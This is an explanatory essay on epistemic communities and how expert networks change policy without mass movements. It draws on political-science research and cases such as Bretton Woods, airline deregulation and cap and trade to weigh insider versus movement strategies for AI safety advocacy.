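# Epistemic communities and policy change without mass movements

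## What an epistemic community is and how it is supposed to work

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments sometimes change policy on technical matters that few voters have raised. The standard examples include the specialists who promoted nuclear arms control and the scientists who warned about the ozone layer. Most other explanations of policy start from power, money or votes, so the claim that a small group mattered because of its knowledge is fairly bold. The idea also appeals to people who want policy change but have no mass movement behind them, including many who work on AI safety.

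*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the term "epistemic community" to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968, and credits the political scientist Ernst Haas with bringing it into the study of international relations. Haas's son Peter gave it the definition that most scholars still use in a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

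### The four shared features

Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to that issue, lists four things that members must have in common. An invented case makes them easier to see. Two countries pump water from the same aquifer, a layer of rock that holds groundwater, and wells near the coast begin to turn salty. About thirty hydrologists, some in universities and some in the two water ministries, start working on the problem. They form an epistemic community if they share:

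1. Values, which Haas calls principled beliefs. The hydrologists think that people who will live on that coast in fifty years have as good a claim to the water as people who live there now.
2. Causal beliefs. They think that heavy pumping lowers the water table and lets seawater move inland, so that less pumping would stop the salt.
3. Tests of validity. They agree on what would settle an argument among themselves, such as readings from monitoring wells, or a model that reproduces past readings.
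4. A common policy enterprise. They all work toward meters on large wells and a joint cap on pumping, and they believe that people will be better off for it.

The group sets its own tests of validity, and Haas doubts that outsiders could always recognize them, let alone apply them. He allows members to be natural scientists, economists, engineers or anyone else with a strong claim to knowledge that a society values. He does not count a whole profession as an epistemic community. Economists in general, for example, are too divided about what is good, but a school within economics, such as the followers of Keynes, could qualify.

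The features mainly help distinguish epistemic communities from other groups that want things from governments. In the table below, the columns on values and causal beliefs follow Haas's classification, and the rest continues the invented case.

| Type of group | Who they are in the example | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | What they do if new data show that pumping is not the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
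| Epistemic community | The thirty hydrologists | Yes | Yes | Withdraw the cap and look for a better explanation |
| Interest group | Firms that make water meters | Yes | No | Go on lobbying for meters |
| Mass movement | Coastal residents who march and boycott produce from irrigated farms | Yes | No | Mostly keep marching, since the water is still salty |
| Profession | All hydrologists in both countries | No | Yes | Publish and dispute the data, having never had a joint view on the cap |
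| Government department | A water ministry | No | No | Protect the programmes for which it has staff and money |

The last column gives Haas's sharpest criterion, which is that experts whose causal beliefs turn out to be wrong should leave the policy debate, whereas an interest group would stay in it. He points to the international management of whaling, where the whale biologists differed in this way from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against it. In *Epistemic Communities*, a handbook chapter that reviews the research, Dunlop (2011) doubts that anyone can be both apolitical and politically powerful, because experts who want a policy have to argue and bargain alongside everybody else. The categories also overlap in practice, since a hydrologist can work for a ministry and still belong to the thirty.

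"Expert network" is a looser term for any small group of specialists who seek to shape policy, whether or not they meet Haas's four conditions. A mass movement is sustained, organized action by large numbers of ordinary people, such as protests, boycotts, petitions or bloc voting. The residents in the table are a mass movement only if they keep up their action beyond one angry public meeting.

### From uncertainty to a government post

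Haas describes the route from knowledge to policy in three stages: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization.

The process starts when officials do not know what to do. In the aquifer case, they can see that the wells are turning salty, but they cannot tell how far the salt will spread, or whether a cap at home would help if the neighbouring country kept pumping. Haas identifies both kinds of uncertainty. A state's success depends on what other states choose, and nobody can fully estimate the consequences of acting. Officials often don't notice how little they understand, so they usually seek advice only after a crisis or a failed policy. A shock also helps the experts because leaders become unsure who their allies are and which strategies will keep them in power, and the usual procedures stop working. Leaders who already know what they want, and who will reward them for it, have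 less need of expert advice.

Sometimes the experts themselves cause the shock, when a finding reaches the news and alarms both officials and the public. Haas mentions this only briefly, but it weakens any attempt to use his theory as proof that experts can do without the public, because in these cases public alarm helps the experts get officials' attention.

The next stage is interpretation. Officials want an account of how the problem works and what would follow from each choice, more than they want raw data or guesses about their neighbour's intentions. Whoever constructs that account brings values to it as well as knowledge. Suppose each government had assumed that its interest lay in pumping as much as possible before the other did. If both accept the seawater explanation, each now has an interest in the other's restraint and a reason to offer its own. Both still want water, but their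 new belief about how to keep getting it has changed what they see as their interests. This claim is central to the theory and separates Haas from scholars who treat a state's interests as given.

Experts also shape the choice in a simpler way, by telling officials which options will not work. The officials still decide, but they have fewer options to consider.

Haas grants that officials may want experts to justify a policy they have already picked, or to take the blame if it fails. He adds that experts brought in for these reasons sometimes push a policy further than the officials had planned. Dunlop gives the point more weight and distinguishes communities that formed on their own in research from those that governments put together for a purpose. Her examples of the second kind include the committee under Jacques Delors that worked out how the European Union could reach a monetary union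 its leaders already wanted. In such cases expert advice will closely match government policy, but the match is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

The third stage, institutionalization, comes after the crisis fades. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats (the permanent staffs) of international bodies. A hydrologist who runs the well-licensing office designs the forms, hires the junior staff and drafts the background paper for the next meeting with the neighbouring country. Officials whom the experts have persuaded in one state then try to persuade their counterparts in others. Haas expects a group in this position to stay until some later crisis discredits its advice. He also thinks that cooperation may continue even when no state is still strong enough to compel the rest. One can check that claim by looking at what became of the licensing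 office and the cap under a government that disliked both.

Haas writes that the distribution of power among and within states limits what experts can achieve. His limiting case is John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the economic order that followed the Second World War, from which he concludes that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". He is also clear that the theory concerns influence, not correctness, so a united and well-placed community can be wrong. Cross notes that the arms controllers persuaded officials with ideas about nuclear war that nobody could test.

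### How to test the claim

Showing that experts mattered is hard. Haas calls the research techniques "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first works out who belongs to the community, for instance from names that recur on delegation lists or among the people who draft briefing papers. The researcher identifies members' beliefs from their early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. If members use formal models, the researcher can check whether the models have the same key variables and equations. The researcher then traces what members did and whom they met, asks which other outcomes were plausible at the time, and looks for explanations that do not involve experts.

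After that, the method relies mostly on comparison. Haas asks for studies of officials before, during and after the community was active, and of countries and organizations with and without such a community. If two neighboring countries adopted the same pumping cap in the same year but only one had active hydrologists, those hydrologists were probably not the cause of their country's cap.

*Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová 2018) compares two countries that both had a community of specialists in health technology assessment, the practice of reviewing evidence on a drug or procedure before deciding whether public money should pay for it. The Polish community formed around 2002 and the Czech one around 2011, both with the aim of making such reviews an official part of the health system. The Polish experts ran workshops and training for ministry officials, and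 key members gained influence inside the ministry. They convinced the minister that assessment would help with complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of public health benefits, two problems the minister already faced. The Czech experts also pursued their goal actively but had not reached it when Löblová wrote.

So the presence of an epistemic community is not enough. It is harder to say why the Czechs failed. Löblová lists the usual scholarly explanations for why experts fail: they never won over decision-makers, they lost to rivals or public opinion, the issue was too political or the community too divided, or officials felt no need for advice. Comparing two countries cannot show which of the four explanations is right, particularly when one community had a nine-year head start.

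### What later critics objected to

Haas used the label more carefully in the 1992 volume than many of its readers have since. He wrote that the volume covered five epistemic communities, which dealt with trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer and food aid. He called two other groups, bank regulators and Ikenberry's economists, only "epistemic-like" and presented them as useful partly because they differed from the rest. But Cross, looking back, lists central bankers and the postwar economists among the volume's epistemic communities, and Dunlop also treats the economists as an epistemic community.

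Dunlop found that this loose usage was widespread. In the 638 works she counted that cited Haas's introduction, spread over 54 disciplines, authors rarely identified a community by its four shared beliefs. They more often used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. The citation count is therefore better evidence of the term's popularity than of how often the causal chain has worked.

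Cross argues that most research on epistemic communities has looked at scientists and similar technical specialists, one case at a time. She wants more comparison and a broader definition that includes diplomats, generals and clergy, with professional training and internal cohesion as the marks of a strong community. "Free Tibet" activists still fall outside this definition because moral conviction moves them more than professional expertise does. Some groups of undoubted experts do not qualify either. A later article, *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* (Cross, 2015), examined the European Defence Agency and the European Union's intelligence analysis centre and found no epistemic community in either. It attributes this to rigid hierarchy and a narrow mandate in the defence agency, and to the habit of secrecy in the intelligence profession. Bringing specialists together in a government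 body therefore does not by itself create an epistemic community.

Löblová writes in her doctoral dissertation that negative cases are "often ignored in literature and policy debates". Cross suggests that researchers study failed cases as well as successful ones, and Dunlop calls Haas's own cases "extreme examples" that show the most influence experts can have.

Anyone who wants to copy successful expert groups needs to study the failures too. Suppose a hundred groups have sought a policy and ten have got it, and a scholar finds that all ten had a united membership, friends in the ministry and a recent crisis to point to. If sixty of the ninety failed groups had the same advantages, then groups with those advantages succeeded ten times in seventy. If only ten of the failed groups had them, the rate was ten in twenty. A scholar who studies only the ten successes cannot tell which is true.

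The concentration on science similarly distorts the picture of how easily experts influence policy. Dunlop found that environmental cases were by far the most common, and Cross's survey of the research lists respected quantitative data and problems in nature rather than society among the conditions that favour experts. Hydrologists, for example, can drill another well and take a reading. Experts whose measurements are in dispute will probably find it harder to influence policy than the average case study suggests.

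David Toke argued that Haas gave experts too much credit at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Dunlop, in an earlier article also titled *Epistemic Communities*, replied that Toke had misread Haas as claiming that experts or their knowledge are superior, but she called him perceptive about experts' uneasy relations with other groups. Toke's objection still holds, because a study that follows experts' papers and meetings may miss the letters from constituents that made a minister willing to listen to the experts.

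### Cause, public and durability

People who cite arms control or the ozone treaty as a victory for experts tend to conflate three questions that need separate evidence.

Governments might have made the same change without the experts, because a powerful industry had come to support it or a rival state had forced the issue. The before-and-after and with-and-without comparisons help test whether the experts caused the change. Evidence that they were present when the policy was made helps little, if at all.

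The absence of a mass movement does not by itself show that experts changed policy without public influence. Salience, the amount of attention the general public pays to an issue, can be high even when the public is not organized. If every household on the coast is complaining about salty tap water, officials who adopt the cap may be following the hydrologists' advice and also thinking about the next election, and an accurate account would have to give weight to both.

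Durability here means that a policy keeps its legal force, funding and purpose after the people who made it have left office. A policy can stop working without being repealed. The cap on groundwater pumping, for example, may remain law for decades after a new government has stopped paying the inspectors who read the meters. Durability may depend partly on whether the policy has a constituency, meaning people or organizations outside government who gain from it and will defend it. The coastal towns whose wells recovered would be one if they remember why the wells recovered, but the firms that make the meters would probably be more reliable.

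## The view that a small expert network is enough

Some scholars and advocates think a policy can last without outside defenders because the staff of the institution that runs it will keep it going. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist who wrote the 1992 volume's article on arms control, made this argument with Haas in the volume's conclusion, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*. They describe international politics as an evolutionary process in which experts invent policies, spread them from country to country and influence which ones governments choose. Afterward, they write, the experts' influence persists "mainly through the institutions that they help create".

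When the hydrologist who designed the well licenses retires, for example, her successor will probably go on issuing them, since the staff and the well owners already know the form. In his introduction to the volume, Haas argues that organizations do not keep checking whether their past choices still make sense, and rarely reopen them without a crisis. One of his examples is Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing tanker safety regulations to offshore rigs. This habit helps experts who got a good rule adopted, but it would also preserve a bad one.

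Adler and Haas write that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power on behalf of the practices that experts helped to create. Inertia protects a policy much better against officials who have forgotten why it exists than against officials who want to get rid of it.

### When experts can expect to succeed

Scholars who stress expert influence expect it only under certain conditions. Officials must be uncertain, and the experts must agree with one another. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to decide on political grounds. Cross, summarizing earlier research, reports that experts are more persuasive when they can reach all the top decision-makers and when they join the debate early enough to shape its terms. It also helps if rival networks are less united and if the proposed policy fits an institution's existing norms.

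It is less clear whether distance from political conflict helps experts influence policy. Studies cited by Haas found that direct cooperation between officials in different countries weakened as an issue became more salient. But the political scientist Claudio Radaelli, whose work Cross summarizes, argued that experts persuade officials when an issue is both uncertain and politically salient. His view fits Haas's remark about findings that alarm the public.

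### The postwar monetary agreement

Haas's limiting case allows a comparison between a politically contentious subject and a calmer one. *A World Economy Restored* (Ikenberry 1992) follows British and American officials through wartime talks about the postwar economy. The talks on trade, the contentious subject, failed, but the talks on money led to the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, which set rules for exchange rates and created the International Monetary Fund.

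In the summer of 1941 the British economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington to negotiate the terms of Lend-Lease, the American program of wartime aid, and the first dispute was over trade. The State Department under Cordell Hull wanted a clause committing Britain to end imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire and Commonwealth. Keynes objected that the clause amounted to a return to the gold standard, which had already failed. He called it "the lunatic proposals of Mr. Hull" and went home without agreeing to it.

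Treasury officials in both countries then turned to exchange rates and credit. Harry Dexter White, who ran foreign economic policy at the US Treasury, drafted a plan for a fund that would help countries short of foreign currency. Keynes drafted a more generous one, under which an international body would create $25 billion to $30 billion of a new currency. They disagreed mainly about how much credit surplus countries, above all the United States, would have to extend. In September 1943 the British gave up the idea of unlimited liability for creditors, and the two teams settled the rest by compromise.

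White had wanted the talks to run this way. In July 1942 he told a British official that the experts should reach agreement before policymakers came in. He was fairly optimistic that the experts could then influence their own administrations, but less optimistic about Congress.

| Condition | Trade talks, 1941 | Monetary talks, 1942–1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Hull and his officials had wanted free trade for years | Many politicians found the subject too complex to tell where their interests lay |
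| Agreement among the negotiators | Keynes and the State Department disagreed on principle | Both teams wanted stable, convertible currencies and an international fund, and argued about its size and rules |
| Access | Keynes negotiated for Britain, with State Department officials | Keynes negotiated for Britain, with White for the US Treasury |
| Distance from conflict | Imperial preference split British politicians | The subject was less contentious, with room for a middle position |

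Keynes took part in both sets of talks, so his access cannot explain the difference.

The monetary agreement supports part of the case for experts. In Ikenberry's view, American power and interests explain why the postwar economy was open to trade, but not why the rules left governments so much room to pursue full employment. He credits the economists with that.

He also gives reasons to doubt that the economists were enough. Congress and Parliament had to ratify the agreement, and he thinks its broad appeal mattered more there than the expertise behind it. Free traders expected it to expand trade, while Keynesians expected it to bring economic management to the whole world. That left New York bankers, isolationists and supporters of high tariffs looking like an odd collection of opponents. Mainstream opinion about what governments owed the unemployed had also changed between the wars, which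 created what he calls a diffuse public "demand" for such a plan.

The experts agreed partly because of who took part. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, disliked bankers and recruited economists who favored the planning of Roosevelt's New Deal. John Williams, a professor with a more conventional plan, joined the main discussion group outside government but soon dropped out.

### Bills that few people notice

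White doubted that experts could win over Congress. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias (2021) argue in the newsletter *Slow Boring* that Congress is easier to move than it looks, as long as the public is not paying attention. They call this the "Secret Congress" theory.

Bazelon and Yglesias argue that on a prominent issue, members of the party that lacks the presidency have a reason to refuse any deal, because a popular bipartisan law makes the president look successful. A member who votes for a deal may also face a primary challenger who promises to fight harder. Nobody loses a primary over an obscure bill, so members can bargain over its contents and take credit for it at home. Bazelon and Yglesias cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that presidential leadership on an issue tends to drive the parties in Congress further apart. Their examples of quiet laws include a ban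 on plastic microbeads in beauty products and a 2020 act against money laundering. Another, which few people thought of as a climate bill, invested $35 billion in clean energy research under President Trump.

They advise briefing congressional staff and helping interested members legislate, rather than building a mass membership group. They acknowledge that loud partisan advocacy can work if it produces a landslide election.

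*The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship*, in Brown Political Review, suggests that these bills may have been popular enough with both parties to pass anyway, and that reporters may have ignored them because there was no fight to cover. The infrastructure law of 2021 received heavy coverage and still passed the Senate with a bipartisan majority. Bazelon and Yglesias list obscure bills that passed but don't say how many failed, so their list cannot show that obscurity improves a bill's chances. Lee's research is better evidence because it compares issues that presidents champion with issues they leave alone.

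Some people would object to the strategy even if it worked. According to Haas, several critics complain that handing decisions to specialists limits the public's access to power.

### The case against an AI safety movement

Some people in AI safety reason the same way. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that insiders do valuable work through research, expert advice and patient negotiation with officials, and that a movement would make this work harder. He wrote when the protest group PauseAI was growing and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book meant to alarm general readers about advanced AI. Advocates had won little recently, and some had concluded that they needed voters' support.

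Leicht's main reason is that the useful policy keeps changing. If advocates had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, he writes, their demands would have been basically unworkable by 2025. A small group of specialists can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but people who joined a movement to win it may see the change as a betrayal. Leicht points to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and could not easily have moved them on to another. Road-safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because anyone can count road deaths, but no such count exists for the risk of extinction from AI.

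He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulation want it because they worry about jobs or the environment, or distrust technology companies, not because of the technical arguments about losing control of AI systems. Those worries lead to simpler demands, which he thinks would come to set the movement's direction as the 2028 presidential election approaches. Politicians could then satisfy voters who "want AI regulation" with laws that do little about the dangers that worry safety researchers.

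The damage could spread to organizations that stayed out of the protests. Few people know the field well, so officials and journalists would judge it by its most visible protesters. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radical groups can help moderate ones when the two are clearly separate. He doubts that anyone would see them as separate here, because both would probably depend on the same funders. Officials might also start to dismiss real public support as something those funders had paid for.

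Leicht's best evidence for the value of real public support is a 2025 vote in which ninety-nine senators struck out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He credits popular opposition that reached them through conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and he thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. He argues that if safety groups had spent the previous year organizing on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls to senators as the work of a lobby.

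That last point is a guess, but the vote itself is some evidence against relying on experts alone. Members of both parties voted together on an issue that had drawn vocal popular opposition, and Leicht gives the public much of the credit. He wants the public to be sympathetic but unorganized, with small groups speaking for particular people. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress on legislation about child sexual abuse material, and he would welcome similar groups for workers and artists. Such groups are constituencies, though they are far too small to be a mass movement.

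He bases his predictions about a movement on analogy, since no AI safety movement was large enough in 2025 to test them. He also assumes that unorganized public support will last until advocates need it, which people who want to broaden the field's base doubt.

### Who defends a policy that nobody has heard of

A policy that gets little public attention faces little opposition, but it also has few defenders. Suppose Congress quietly gives $20 million a year to an office that tests AI models. No election challenger attacks the members who voted for it, but voters also don't notice when a committee drops the money from the budget six years later.

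One good reply is that a technical policy may need few defenders if few people want it gone. Most cosmetics companies that have changed their products to comply with the microbead ban, for example, have little to gain from spending money to bring the beads back. Bazelon and Yglesias also point out that the United States has unusually many points at which somebody can block a bill. A bill to repeal a law has to get past the same points. Together with the organizational habits that Haas describes, these conditions may let a technical law survive for decades with no active supporters outside the agency that enforces it.

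How far the reply holds depends on the kind of policy. An office that relies on yearly funding or a president's order can disappear without a repeal vote. Firms that keep paying for a rule will keep noticing it, even after others lose interest. Haas also expects organizations to reopen old choices in a crisis, when the public may start paying attention and the experts may have to defend a policy to people who have never heard of it. The microbead ban probably faces none of these dangers, but an office that tests AI companies' models and is funded yearly could face all of them.

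## The view that reforms without a constituency do not last

Political scientists who study what happens to laws after enactment put less trust in organizational habit than Haas and Adler did. They ask who would lose something if the law went away, and whether those people are organized. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". Scholars now call this policy feedback, in which an enacted policy creates supporters or opponents who affect what happens to it later.

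### How a policy gains defenders

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the early research and described several ways a policy can build its own constituency. One is by giving people resources. For example, Sweden let trade unions run unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join and helped build powerful labor confederations.

A policy can also give people a reason to organize. Veterans of the American Civil War organized to demand better pensions after Congress had already made them more generous. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, attracted members by selling them health insurance, which they needed at first because public benefits for the elderly were inadequate and later because Medicare left gaps.

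Finally, people make long-term plans around a policy and would lose if it were repealed, which protects the policy even if nobody campaigns for it. In the aquifer example, a farmer who bought expensive drip irrigation because of the pumping cap would not want his neighbors to start pumping freely again. Pierson's main example is Social Security, the US public pension, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Switching to private savings would force one generation to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own. Pierson thinks this ruled out any major privatization under Ronald Reagan. Margaret Thatcher's government could push Britons toward private pensions because Britain's earnings-related scheme was still new.

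Not every policy gains defenders this way. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) describe Model Cities, a 1960s program meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its backers made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total budget. Each place got so little that nobody cared much about keeping the program, and within a few years the government merged it into another funding stream.

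Pierson warned that his examples were only illustrations and that nobody knew how common feedback effects were. Andrea Campbell, who studied how Social Security turned older Americans into active voters, later complained that researchers had mostly picked cases where feedback had appeared, a weakness that research on epistemic communities shares.

### How a policy gains enemies

A policy can also weaken its own support, an effect that Patashnik and Weaver (2020) call self-undermining feedback in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*. The policy may impose losses that organized groups did not foresee, give politicians a way to frighten voters, or draw attention to new alternatives.

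Pierson takes one example from the political scientist David Vogel. The regulatory laws that Congress passed in the early 1970s applied to many industries. Executives who had rarely worked together noticed that they shared interests, and they founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 collapsed much faster. It gave older Americans prescription drug coverage and charged the richest up to $800 extra. Opponents claimed, falsely, that everyone would pay the maximum. Support fell even among poorer people who stood to gain the most, and about a year later Congress repealed the act by large margins. Older Americans were about as well organized as any group in the country, but their organization did not protect a benefit they believed would cost them money.

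Patashnik and Weaver argue that policy analysts rarely consider whether a reform will have the political support to last. When analysts think about politics at all, they usually ask whether a proposal can pass.

### Reforms that experts won

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examines several admired reforms and argues that the ones that last destroy the old arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups around a policy and change the politics of the issue. Two of these reforms began with experts but had very different outcomes.

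Tax specialists had argued for decades that the United States should tax more kinds of income at lower rates. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 largely followed their advice. *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer 2019) recounts that the act cut the top individual rate from 50 to 28 percent, reduced fourteen tax brackets to two and removed or limited many tax breaks. Leaders of both parties worked on the act. Months before it passed, the economist Milton Friedman predicted that lobbyists would win the old loopholes back and invent new ones.

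He was mostly right. Congress raised the top rate to 31 percent in 1990 and 39.6 percent in 1993. Tax breaks fell from 8.7 percent of GDP before the act to 6 percent by 1988, but were back up to 7.5 percent by 2002. Patashnik blames the way Congress writes tax law, which the act did not change. The same few committees could still hand out tax breaks, and members still had reasons to do so.

Mehrotra and Bayer add that the act never had much public support and did nothing about the growing budget deficit. The deficit probably explains much of the rise in rates, since it would have put pressure on any tax cut. The return of the tax breaks is better evidence for Patashnik, because new breaks make a deficit worse. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for some of them.

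The reform partly survived, since rates and tax breaks both stayed below their old levels. Thorndike (2011), writing in Tax Notes, nonetheless considers the 1981 tax cuts more lasting, because they changed the politics of taxation while the 1986 act changed only the policy. The 1981 law adjusted tax brackets for inflation, so rising prices no longer pushed people into higher rates without a vote in Congress.

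Airline deregulation owed just as much to experts. Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled the fares and routes of interstate airlines. Bailey reports in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that academics found that fares were about half as high in states with little regulation. The law professor Stephen Breyer designed congressional hearings on the subject in 1975, and the economist Alfred Kahn began loosening the rules from inside the board in 1977.

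The 1978 act included a clause to abolish the board. Once the board closed, airlines that missed their protection had no agency to lobby. Others had reorganized their routes around hub airports and would have lost money if the old rules had come back. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose (2014) found little reason to second-guess deregulation decades later. The Nation (2025) blamed it for delays, overcrowding and price gouging, but Congress has not restored the old controls.

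Airline passengers did not organize to defend deregulation. Patashnik and Zelizer explain that people who each gain a little from a policy rarely do. They think such a policy survives when it changes institutions or gives companies something to protect. Airline deregulation is also easier to keep in place than most safety rules would be, because it needs no yearly budget and reversing it would mean building a new agency.

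Three of Patashnik's other cases fall between these two:

- **Farm subsidies.** The Freedom to Farm Act of 1996 replaced subsidies tied to crop prices with fixed payments that would shrink over time. When prices fell in 1998, Congress began voting emergency aid, and the 2002 farm law brought back price-linked payments. Congress ended the fixed payments in 2014 and raised the guaranteed prices in 2025. Farmers did keep their new freedom to choose what to plant, and Patashnik calls the act a "mixed case". The farm lobby, which earlier farm policy had helped to build, came through the reform intact.
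- **Sulphur dioxide trading.** The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 capped the pollution that causes acid rain and let power companies trade permits to emit it. The companies and brokers who held permits had a stake in the market, but it faded after a federal court ruled against a related pollution rule in 2008 and later rules limited trading between states. Permits that had cost over $1,000 a ton in 2005 were almost worthless by 2012. Emissions kept falling under other rules, so the goal outlasted the market that experts had designed for it.
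- **Government purchasing.** In the 1990s the Clinton administration and Congress gave officials more freedom in choosing suppliers. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports Patashnik's view that the changes won over career staff and gained new supporters among technology companies. But the old interest groups survived, including the lawyers who challenge contract awards, and Congress still had reasons to interfere.

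These cases fit Patashnik's explanation fairly well, but he chose them and already knew how they had turned out. Studies that count every program or agency of a certain kind are a better test.

### How long programs survive

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed all 2,059 domestic programs that the US federal government created between 1971 and 2003. They studied when programs ended and how that risk changed as the party that had created them gained or lost seats. According to Patashnik and Zelizer's summary, a program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and the risk slowly declines after that. At that rate, about nine in ten programs last at least ten years.

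Good Authority's *The policy consequences of the 2010 election* reports that a program's chance of ending doubles when the party that enacted it loses 10 percent of its seats in Congress, and falls by 80 percent when the party gains 10 percent. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a spike in program terminations in the first year of the Reagan administration. But doubling a 1 percent risk still leaves a small risk, and the same election losses reduced program spending by only about a tenth of one percent.

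Policies change much more often than they end. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programs have a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each year of their first decade, which adds up to more than a third of programs over the ten years. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, whom Patashnik and Zelizer cite, found that Congress amends laws more often if many members opposed them at the start, although some of those amendments are friendly.

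*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), a study of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, estimates that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work, slightly later than one would expect. The risk is lower when different parties control Congress and the presidency.

These studies undermine the old belief that government programs last forever, but they support the constituency view only indirectly. Berry and his colleagues measured which party held power, so a program may have survived because its party kept winning or because both parties feared its beneficiaries. Their data also cover only domestic programs that Congress enacted, not presidents' orders.

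Repealing a law is hard even for a party that wants to do it. Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, whose author co-wrote a history of congressional repeals, predicted that Republicans in the Congress elected in 2024 would find it surprisingly difficult to undo Democratic laws. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had the features that Patashnik and Zelizer consider dangerous to a law's survival, including a narrow party-line vote and opponents who kept fighting it. Republicans tried and failed to repeal it in 2017, by which time millions of people had insurance through it.

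### The climate bill that failed in 2010

Theda Skocpol, whose history of Civil War pensions gave Pierson his example, used similar reasoning in *Naming the Problem* (2013) to explain why Democrats failed to pass a national limit on greenhouse gases while they controlled Congress and the White House. Their bill would have set up cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits, as they already did for sulphur dioxide. The House passed it 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

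Much of the plan came from the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of environmental groups and large companies. Its members negotiated terms that both sides could accept and hoped that some Republican senators would support them. Skocpol argues that they misread the Republican Party, whose activists and voters had turned against climate policy, and lacked organized supporters across the country to push back. She contrasts them with the campaign for health reform, which built a coalition in many states before its bill passed in March 2010. She recommends that any future bill send the money from permits to households, so that ordinary people would have something to defend.

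Joseph Romm, who wrote about climate policy, put more of the blame on President Obama, who had made health care his priority. The country was also in a deep slump, and the bill needed sixty votes in a Senate where several Democrats represented coal states. Skocpol compares only two bills, and it is easier to rally people around health insurance than around a cooler climate decades away.

Canada later tried something close to her remedy, returning most of the money from its federal carbon price to households. The opposition campaigned hard against the policy, and the government ended the consumer charge in April 2025. Such payments do not guarantee a constituency if people notice the cost more than the payment.

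### An elite network that lasted

The conservative legal movement is hard to reconcile with the view that insiders always lose in the end. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles describes how conservatives in the 1970s kept winning elections while law schools, bar associations and foundations remained liberal. Business donors funded conservative law firms to bring public interest cases. The firms achieved little, partly because they depended on local companies that disliked fights over principle.

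Later organizers spent more on people and ideas. Law students founded the Federalist Society in 1982. It held debates instead of filing lawsuits. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programs in law and economics at leading universities. A student who joined the society could meet sympathetic professors, work for a conservative judge, take a job in Reagan's Justice Department and later help younger members get similar jobs.

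The movement therefore had a constituency, but largely one of lawyers whose careers and friendships depended on the movement. It also kept its main organizations outside government, so an election defeat could not close them. The hydrologists who all took jobs in the water ministry would have no outside organization to fall back on.

Other expert networks may find the lawyers' approach hard to copy. The lawyers had the support of a mass movement of voters who opposed abortion and pressed Republican presidents to appoint conservative judges. Those judges also serve for life, so a single appointment can shape the law for thirty years, whereas most officials whom expert networks place in government leave much sooner.

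### The argument for broadening AI safety's base

Some AI safety advocates now make the constituency argument about their own field. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, concluded in a 2025 report that most AI safety advocacy had been "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), which quotes the report, calls the insiders' victories fragile. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included transparency rules. The European Union was already planning to weaken and delay its AI Act, which included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had supported.

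The executive order is weak evidence that AI safety lacked a constituency, since a new president can cancel it with a signature. In Europe, an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). But The Next Web (August 2026) reported that the European Commission could now inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers. The testing rules that safety advocates cared about most apply to those models, so an important part of what the insiders won has survived so far.

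The advocates of a broader base disagree with Leicht's warning that other causes would take over the movement. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from using many tactics at once, from local campaigns to shareholder activism. She thinks this works because the groups share an overall goal, and she isn't sure that people worried about AI could agree on one. Screenwriters on strike over AI and researchers worried about losing control of it may not want the same law.

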